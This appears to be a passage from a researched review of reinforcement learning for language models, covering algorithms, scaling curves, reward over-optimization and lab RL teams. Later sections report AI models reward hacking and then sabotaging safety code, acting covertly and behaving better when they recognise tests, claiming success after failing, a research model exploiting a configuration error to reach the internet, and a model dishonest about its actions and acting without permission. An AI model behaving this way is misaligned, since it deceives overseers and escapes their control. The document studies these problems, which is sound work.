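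*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, instead recommends GSPO as the default for MoE models. In one of its runs, accuracy stayed at 1.2% for a long time before climbing to nearly 30%. It also warns of two easy mistakes. GSPO's clipping never takes effect with GRPO's limits of ±0.2, and almost everything gets clipped if the code multiplies the token ratios without averaging them. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) also used GSPO, for its stability on MoE models, to train agents that write and answer peer reviews. GSPO clearly can work outside Alibaba, but the failures on two large MoE models undermine the claim that it solves MoE instability in general.

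### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours, about 1,700 times as many as Li's OXRL study. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. After every 100 updates, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

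$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. For their standard run, Khatri and colleagues fitted $A$ = 0.61, $B$ = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours. With these values, the policy makes 90% of its total gain in the first 8,000 GPU-hours. Because $A$ is separate from $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, the fit can show how good a method can get as well as how fast it improves. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead at first have lower ceilings and later fall behind.

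The first experiments each changed one part of a basic GRPO-like recipe, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the performance ceiling substantially. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Leaving uniform groups out of the average also raised it, as did permanently removing problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference.

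Another change sent each new version of the policy immediately to the processors generating rollouts, even in the middle of a rollout. This mainly sped up training, because fewer processors sat idle. The paper's main text reports similar ceilings with and without the change, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling.

ScaleRL combines the best of these choices. To check each one, Khatri and colleagues reversed it alone and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings now all fell within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. Even returning to DAPO's loss or giving up the 32-bit calculation hardly changed the ceiling. The changes may overlap because several prevent the same kind of instability. CISPO still had a steeper curve than DAPO (2.01 against 1.77) and was much less sensitive to its clipping limit.

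Within the ScaleRL recipe, the choices that clearly raised the ceiling made the model, the batch or the answers larger:

| Run | Ceiling ($A$) | GPU-hours to half the gain ($C_{\text{mid}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per update) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batch, 2,048 rollouts | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

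With the total number of rollouts fixed, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 per prompt made little difference. Larger batches also prevented results on other tests from levelling off early, which happened with small batches even as the pass rate on held-out validation problems continued to rise.

### How good were the forecasts?

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and it closely predicted the rest. This was an easy prediction because the run had little left to gain. According to the fitted values, the policy had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The pass rate could therefore rise by only about three percentage points in the second half, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. The forecast for Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, was slightly harder because the pass rate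 could rise by up to six points.

The match does show that training remained stable, whereas some of the other recipes tested were unstable. The choice of curve also mattered. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training, implied an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the same first half.

These forecasts also extrapolate each run from its own early stages, rather than predicting a large run from a separate small one. The standard run's ceiling of 0.61 would have been too low for the run with larger batches and much too low for Scout. Khatri and colleagues leave the effects of model size and pre-training to future work.

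Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether curves fitted early in training predict later results, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted two curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, nearly doubling the compute. One was ScaleRL's S-shaped curve, and the other rises by the same amount each time compute doubles and has no ceiling. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. Over the later updates, the model followed the curve without a ceiling more closely when trained only on mathematics, but levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted, when trained on mathematics and programming.

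The early data therefore did not show which model would level off, so comparing methods by ceilings estimated from short runs may be unreliable. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues' own programming forecasts had worked well, but they had tested only on problems like those used in training.

### Why another lab's system gives different results

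A small difference in software can make a method impractical. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups of responses that all receive the same reward, and at ByteDance this hardly affected training time. Meta's code gave each generating processor a fixed share of the prompts, so a processor that drew many of these uniform groups would have delayed the others. Khatri and colleagues therefore started with larger batches and dropped the uniform groups without replacing them.

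A less visible difference arises because labs usually generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another. Both programs use the same policy, but they do the arithmetic differently and round at different points. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two programs might give the same token raw scores of 20 and 20.125. If the only alternative token has a score of 20 in both, the first token's probability is 50% in one program and 53.1% in the other. In the 32-bit format, values in this range are about 0.000002 apart.

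REINFORCE and GRPO assume that rollouts come from the policy they are updating. If the program that generates the rollouts and the program that trains on them compute different probabilities, the data are slightly off-policy even when the rollouts are fresh. For example, the generating program might give a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program 0.51, a difference of 2%. Over 10,000 tokens, differences of this size in random directions typically add up to about 2 in log probability (0.02 × √10,000), which makes the whole answer about seven times more or less likely in one program than in the other.

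MiniMax found that such a mismatch stopped rewards from growing during training, and reduced it by using 32-bit numbers for the final layer in both programs. Khatri and colleagues later adopted this change. They found that it helped GRPO-like losses and the Scout model a lot, but made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place.

Another remedy leaves the mismatch in place but corrects for it. Truncated importance sampling, which *F-TIS* (2026) attributes to Yao and colleagues, multiplies each token's contribution by

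$$w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},\;C\right)$$

If the training program assigns a token a probability of 0.02 and the generating program assigns it 0.001, the ratio is 20. Capping the ratio at $C$ = 2 reduces the token's weight to 2, so a single token cannot dominate the update. The cap adds a small bias but greatly reduces noise. In *F-TIS*, two models trained together on shared rollouts, and the cap made almost no difference for the smaller model but clearly helped the larger one. Two separate models differ much more than two programs running the same model, so the cap could help less in ordinary training.

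In ScaleRL, CISPO's weight already compares the training program's probability with the generating program's, so it also corrects for the mismatch, which may be why the 32-bit calculation mattered less there. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several corrections on three MoE models, with three seeds each. But all the training used GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and the strongest model already solved 95% of the test problems before RL, which leaves little room to tell the corrections apart.

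The mismatch may also help explain why Khatri and colleagues needed wider limits for GSPO. The Qwen team usually recalculates the old policy's probabilities with the training program, which keeps rounding differences between the training and generating programs out of the ratio. Khatri and colleagues compare the two programs' probabilities directly. In the example with 10,000 tokens, rounding alone would typically move GSPO's average ratio by 0.0002, half the distance to Qwen's upper limit. ScaleRL's rollouts could also be up to eight updates old, which would move the ratio further.

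Sampling settings can also cause a mismatch. A generator that picks only from the most likely tokens follows a different policy from the one the loss assumes. To avoid this, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* samples from the model's full distribution at its normal temperature.

Some failures are bugs. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert warns that the hardest bugs to find let training continue while the model learns the wrong thing. For example, if the code reuses old probabilities where it should calculate new ones, the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect. In other code, a group with identical rewards can cause division by zero. A similar bug might explain OXRL's failed CISPO run.

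### What labs disclose

An outside lab can only look for such differences if it knows how the original system worked. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their intention is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". For example, they leave out the value of the affirmative nudge. They developed all four of their algorithms through trial and error, so the reported tenfold saving in labels also depends on how well they tuned the offline version. If another lab tried the method and found only a threefold saving, nobody could tell whether the original claim was too high or the lab's version lacked an important setting.

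Labs disclose different parts of their work. OpenAI published no details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. MiniMax released M1's weights, CISPO's formula and the cost of the RL run, which would cost about $535,000 in rent for 512 GPUs over three weeks. Khatri and colleagues trained on a public set of mathematics problems and released their code for fitting the curves. Another lab can try a method from its formula alone, but to check a reported result it also needs the starting model, the data and the training code.

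The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the pre-training data, weights, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. Outsiders can therefore repeat individual stages and search the pre-training data for test problems. Researchers didn't have Qwen2.5's pre-training data, so they could only suspect that the model had seen some of the older AIME problems.

In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) argues that openness alone will not be enough. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3* and OLMo and now directs Trillium Labs, said that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, and compared the situation to pre-training at the beginning of 2023. He cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL will grow from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined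 compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training will fall from 67% to 7%.

The recipes have also become more complicated. Lambert described a 2026 approach in which a lab trains a separate specialist model for each field, then distils them into one model. Repeating it takes many RL runs. Rollouts are also getting longer. Lambert cited figures from Microsoft AI showing that the median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. If every update had to wait that long for fresh rollouts, 200 updates would take about a day for mathematics and 13 days for software engineering. Labs can avoid much of the wait by training on slightly older rollouts, but that makes the data more off-policy.

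Lambert thinks the problem is solvable with enough funding and commitment. He is discussing complete recipes at the frontier, and researchers can still study parts of them cheaply, as Li did. Services such as Tinker let people without their own cluster train add-ons for large models. But if methods that lead in short runs can fall behind in long ones, as Khatri and colleagues found, cheap experiments cannot show which method a frontier lab should use.

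## Does efficient training improve behaviour or only the score?

Training improves both behaviour and the score up to a point. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, and a method that learns more from each label can reach it sooner. Training can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure, such as whether a model reports that it failed.

### The over-optimization curve

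Tracking this decline with human judges would be very expensive, because they would have to grade answers again and again throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the policy trained on a smaller model's scores. The gold model's score then served as the true reward, which the researchers could check at any stage. For RL, it followed this curve:

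$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $d$ is the policy's distance from its starting point. The constant $a$ mostly determines the early gains, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.4, the true reward is 1.45 at $d$ = 2 and peaks at 1.79 near $d$ = 4.5. It drops to 1.35 at $d$ = 8, and near $d$ = 12 the policy is no better than when it started. The true reward peaks at $e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e^{a/b}$, so the whole gain is always lost by about 2.7 times the peak distance.

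A better reward model moves the peak outwards. If $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from 4.5 to 10.3 and the best true reward rises from 1.79 to 3.09. Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave higher true rewards and less over-optimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. They found the KL penalty less useful, since it acted like early stopping and left the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

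DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. *Chasing the Tail*, an ICLR 2026 paper, traces over-optimization to reward models' inability to reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. This is another case of poor coverage, since few of the starting policy's answers are that good.

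### Reaching the peak with fewer labels

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Suppose one method raises $d$ by 0.01 per update and another by 0.03, and both train for 400 updates against the reward model in the example above. The slower method ends at $d$ = 4 with a true reward of 1.78. The faster one ends at $d$ = 12 with a true reward of 0.07, although its measured score would be much higher.

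Using fewer labels makes this worse, because the policy covers the same distance with a less accurate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a policy can usefully move after $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With $p$ = 1, the logarithm is 10.6 for 20,000 comparisons and 12.9 for 200,000. Ten times as many labels therefore justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and raise the limit on the gain by about 10%. If the policy moves further than that, it risks over-optimization. The same arithmetic puts label savings in perspective, since a method that really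 needs only a tenth of the labels may be saving its user from a fairly small loss of quality.

The predicted growth was a good fit for experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. However, those experiments picked the best of several answers or reweighted the policy's answers instead of using RL.

The theorem also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the comparisons. Active exploration does use it, so it may beat the limit. More importantly, an online method's new labels correct the reward model in the region the policy has just reached, which should push the peak further out. New labels may not be enough, because DeepMind's online algorithm also needed its affirmative nudge to avoid collapsing. Developers can also use an independent judge to decide when to stop training. Ye and Benton needed one because their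 weak graders kept failing under training pressure.

### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same criteria at every training step, and many of those criteria are generic. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can earn that credit by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI paper, measured the damage with two judges. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 updates, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. When Qwen3-8B trained on medical questions, both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then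 the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit.

Their remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every update, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. All the rollouts for a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judging. Scale Labs announced it in September as a one-line fix.

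Dropout adds more noise to the update for some answers than for others, though it doesn't change the update's average direction before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out. One answer leads its group by 1 point on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten lighter ones. Both leads average 0.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second 0.16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a much noisier signal than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, and it may not be the whole explanation, since noise averages out over many updates.

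The table gives the stronger judge's average score between updates 400 and 600, by the approximate share of criteria dropped.

| Model | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

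Dropping 30% helped in all six comparisons. If it had no effect, all six would come out in its favour by chance about one time in 64, so the benefit is probably real, though its size ranges from 0.7 to 6.4 points.

Dropout mainly slows the decline. On science questions, the 8B model's best score was 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped. The model trained without dropout, saved at its peak, would have scored ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token. Dropout is therefore most useful to labs that can't afford a better judge, but those labs have no good way to check whether it is working.

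Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues' block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them as a unit. This further improved the stronger judge's score at every model size.

Even so, much of the over-crediting remained. With half the criteria dropped, the training judge still credited the 8B model on 37% of medical criteria that the stronger judge rejected, compared with 40% without dropout. The rubric itself can also be the problem, and randomly dropping criteria can't add ones that are missing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that even strong judges applying a rubric can favour answers that judges without one rate worse overall.

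### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader. It makes the score on that task misleading, and it may also affect behaviour elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports such a wider effect. The researchers told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also started to misbehave in unrelated tests. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

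Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies were more effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. A plausible reason is that the model no longer learns to see itself as a rule-breaker.

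Outsiders don't have Anthropic's model or its training tasks, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models with DAPO on programming problems with exploitable tests. When the prompt included both a description of the tests' flaws and an instruction not to cheat, all four models still learned to cheat in most runs.

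The wider misalignment was much less consistent. One seven-billion-parameter OLMo model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, but more than four fifths of that average came from a single test of whether it would frame a colleague, where it misbehaved in 65% of cases. In a set-up that combined the documents with the prompt, the 120-billion-parameter model learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned. The documents alone, before any RL, made two of the models more misaligned, an effect Anthropic had not seen, so some of the later misbehaviour may have come from the documents about cheating.

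Inoculation prompting did not clearly help either, and the highest misalignment on two of the tests occurred with such prompts. Golechha and colleagues tried it with only one small model and with a KL penalty, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's result, but another lab should not assume the remedy will work for it.

None of these experiments compared a sample-efficient method with an ordinary one. A method that learns more from each rare success is likely to learn more from each rare cheat too, if the checker rewards both. For example, DAPO's dynamic sampling would keep a group in which one rollout cheats and the rest fail without cheating, and the update would push the policy towards the cheat.

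### Training against scheming

Developers can also train against misbehaviour directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce covert actions. In these, a model hides or distorts information that matters to its user or developer. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert actions before acting. On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

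The researchers could not rule out that the models' behaviour improved partly because they were aware of being tested. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made this awareness more likely, and more common when they made it less likely.

Test recognition could explain the whole fall in covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%, only if the model recognised 97% of the tests. This assumes that the model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and otherwise does so as often as before training. That share seems high, but nobody can rule it out from the written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

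Golechha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their misaligned models. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. The effects were small, and the researchers tested only two models.

### Admitting failure

A reward for correct answers scores a failed attempt the same whether the model admits the failure, says nothing about it or claims success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how such a reward affects honesty about failure. In their main task, the model gets four numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals a target. They first taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to report its failures, then trained it with GRPO in 20 separate runs, changing only the random seed.

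After 300 updates, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of the problems. Depending on the run, the models admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average was 63%, close to the starting model's 68%, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below. RL made little difference to honesty on average, but how honest any single model became was largely a matter of chance. OLMo models with one billion parameters varied even more, from 7% to 90%.

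Very small differences were enough to cause this. The researchers kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the program split each batch, which alters rounding errors but not the mathematics of the update. Across six splits, admission ranged from 19% to 85%. They also saved one run halfway and continued it ten times with different random rollouts. Those continuations ended between 11% and 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

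This seems to happen because nothing in the reward keeps the behaviour from changing. When the training examples sometimes included the phrase "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it, its frequency after RL ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt instead determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly after RL.

GRPO also discourages admissions of failure more directly, because it penalises the whole of a failed rollout, including the sentence that admits the failure. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding that sentence from the penalty raised the admission rate by 19 points on average. But larger experiments did not show that shielding reliably reduced the differences between runs.

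A KL penalty on failed answers worked better. It cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points, although the small models solved fewer problems. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more problems. Many efficient recipes, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, leave out the KL penalty.

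However, the penalty may have a drawback. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a higher KL penalty more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. They saw this in a few runs and do not claim that it holds in general.

The instability also makes methods hard to compare. To detect a 10-point difference between two methods four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, a lab would need about five runs of each if it measured problem-solving, but about 56 if it measured admission. A single run of each gives almost no evidence of which method produces more honest models. However, Feng and colleagues' task is artificial, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models showed less spread.

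### Safety cases and pauses

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because AI systems gain abilities that their developers find hard to predict.

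Several of OpenAI's guidelines address problems that these experiments revealed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repair tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that can block a run. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second employee must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and that every senior reviewer can veto the run. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of the finished model.

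OpenAI published them during a pause in training. Over the summer, it had already suspended some RL training for two weeks, and Anthropic had suspended RL training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that RL training resumed on 1 October. By then the company had blocked internet access and fixed the weaknesses it had found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the repairs.

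Unlike that pause, which was about containing models, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was about the model's behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to run more RL on the same base model. If honesty varies between runs as much as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, a new run could produce a more or less honest model even with the same method. Training several models and keeping the most honest would then be a remedy, but it would be expensive, and it would work only if the tests measure honesty rather than the ability to recognise a test.

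OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that safety cases have become part of the company's process and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

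Anthropic has also slowed down, but at a different stage of training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company describes the decision as unrelated to any safety incidents. The report also notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

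## Why do AI labs keep dedicated reinforcement learning teams?

Judging by their job postings, AI labs keep RL teams mainly to make their models more capable. In these postings, the labs write a lot about coding and infrastructure and almost nothing about using fewer labels. The clearest exception is at Google DeepMind, where Asghari and colleagues, the eight researchers behind the active exploration experiment, signed their paper as "The Efficient Agent Team". However, the signature is weak evidence of how DeepMind organises its staff.

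Job adverts from Anthropic and OpenAI describe how the companies divide up their RL work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* lists five areas of work for its RL teams: computer use, code, reasoning, infrastructure and fundamental research on RL for language models. OpenAI has a team for RL and reasoning and several others that use RL to train particular abilities or behaviours. DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta have published RL algorithms or large RL experiments, but technical papers rarely explain how a company divides up its work. Companies write adverts to attract applicants, so adverts are better evidence of what a team does than of how well it does it or how many people work on each part.

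### Capability gains between releases

Anthropic credits its RL teams with contributing to every Claude model, and especially to the coding ability and autonomy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI credits the hiring team with the reasoning models o1 and o3 in its job listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, which it files under "RL Capabilities". Another OpenAI team, Post-Training Frontiers, has trained the company's agents with RL since o1. This team also decides which other groups' changes go into the final RL run, according to OpenAI's listing *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*.

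ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and US policy, claimed that improvements within one generation of models, such as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, come entirely from post-training because the models share a base model. It gave no source, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL. In ChinaTalk's own examples, most of the gains in Mistral Large 4 came from RL, while fine-tuning seems to have contributed more to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6.

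RL is therefore important to new releases, but its share of the improvement varies. A lab that can use RL to improve the same base model several times has good reason to keep a permanent RL team. The estimate Lambert cited, that post-training and RL use over half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute, also fits this explanation.

### Running the training

Pre-training uses stored text, but an RL system has to generate rollouts, run the model's code or let the model operate a simulated computer, grade the results, update the policy, and send the new weights back to the processors that generate rollouts. A fault anywhere in this loop can stall a run or spoil it while it keeps going, as MiniMax found when rounding differences kept its rewards from growing.

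Anthropic and OpenAI both hire people specifically for reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (RL Velocity)* describes a team that finds bottlenecks in the RL software and keeps research runs reliable. For its final runs, OpenAI wants engineers who can deal with slow rollout generation, numerical problems and failing hardware. In its general RL advert, Anthropic asks for strong Python and systems design skills but treats RL experience as optional, which suggests that much of the job is engineering.

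ChinaTalk cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of the time in RL post-training. If the stages run one after another, generating rollouts twice as fast shortens a run by more than 35%, while doubling the speed of everything else shortens it by less than 15%.

A faster system saves compute and researchers' time, but it isn't necessarily more sample-efficient, because it may use just as many labels and rollouts as before. It can still help a team develop better methods, since the team can do more runs and repeat its experiments with new random seeds.

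### Tasks and graders

RL for agents needs environments, simulated settings in which a model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. According to ChinaTalk, a lab that wants to teach a model to make good slides may pay a data company to build a copy of PowerPoint. The data company may then hire consultants and designers to write the grading rubric. For programming, data companies buy code written by real businesses, including its bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model gets the code as it was before a fix and has to fix the bug itself.

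An environment also has to suit the model's ability. A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always solves or always fails, so labs have to keep replacing tasks as models improve. ChinaTalk says environments lose value over time, which encourages sellers to find as many buyers as they can early. A lab may have to pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

The spending figures come from interested sources. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and RL environments, who said in February 2026 that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells RL environments, so it benefits if customers believe that everyone is buying them. The figure is also a share, which can rise even if the amount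 of RL work doesn't. If Scale's RL work had stayed the same while its other training work fell by two thirds, RL's share would still have risen from a quarter to a half.

ChinaTalk estimates that American companies are selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. The figure covers all kinds of data, and ChinaTalk says only that "a chunk" of it is RL environments. It presents the trade as a problem for US policy, so a large total supports its argument. One seller, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million annual revenue from Chinese customers, which would be a tenth of the total if the half billion is also an annual figure. ChinaTalk also saw data showing that Mercor, another data company, sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, so demand for these environments extends beyond American labs.

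Labs that buy environments still need an in-house team, because purchased ones can have bugs or rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour. Someone also has to decide what the model should learn. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) describes a job designing coding tasks and building reward signals that capture what "good code" means. It also links to jobs in RL for cybersecurity, for fast code on AI chips and for long, realistic agent tasks. OpenAI's Agent Post-Training team decides what future agents should be able to do and builds the training signal for it, according to the company's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*.

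Reinforcement learning teams' work affects alignment even when their job adverts don't mention it. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, cheating on programming tasks led to wider misbehaviour, so a team that closes loopholes in such tasks may prevent more harm than one that looks for a better loss function.

How many environments a lab needs depends on how well RL generalises. Rane told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, is more optimistic. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he thinks AI is unlikely to end up excelling only at tasks that people have turned into benchmarks or environments, because RL already generalises in practice. If Rane is right, labs will need separate tasks for almost every field and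 many staff to manage them, which would also benefit Scale's business.

### Developing alignment methods

Some RL teams do exist to invent methods. The clearest example is the team OpenAI describes in its advert for a *Researcher, Synthetic RL*. It develops RL algorithms that use artificial environments and feedback to improve capability, generalisation and alignment. Artificial feedback can reduce the need for human labels, though OpenAI doesn't give that as the purpose. In its RL and reasoning advert, OpenAI also asks applicants to advance both alignment and capabilities.

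The OpenAI team whose work most resembles InstructGPT's is called Model Experience. OpenAI says it shapes ChatGPT's default character through human data, reward models and post-training. The Post-Training Frontiers team works on factuality, how much a model should think before it answers, memory, and the use of several agents. So people at OpenAI who train models for usefulness also train some of the behaviour that alignment researchers care about.

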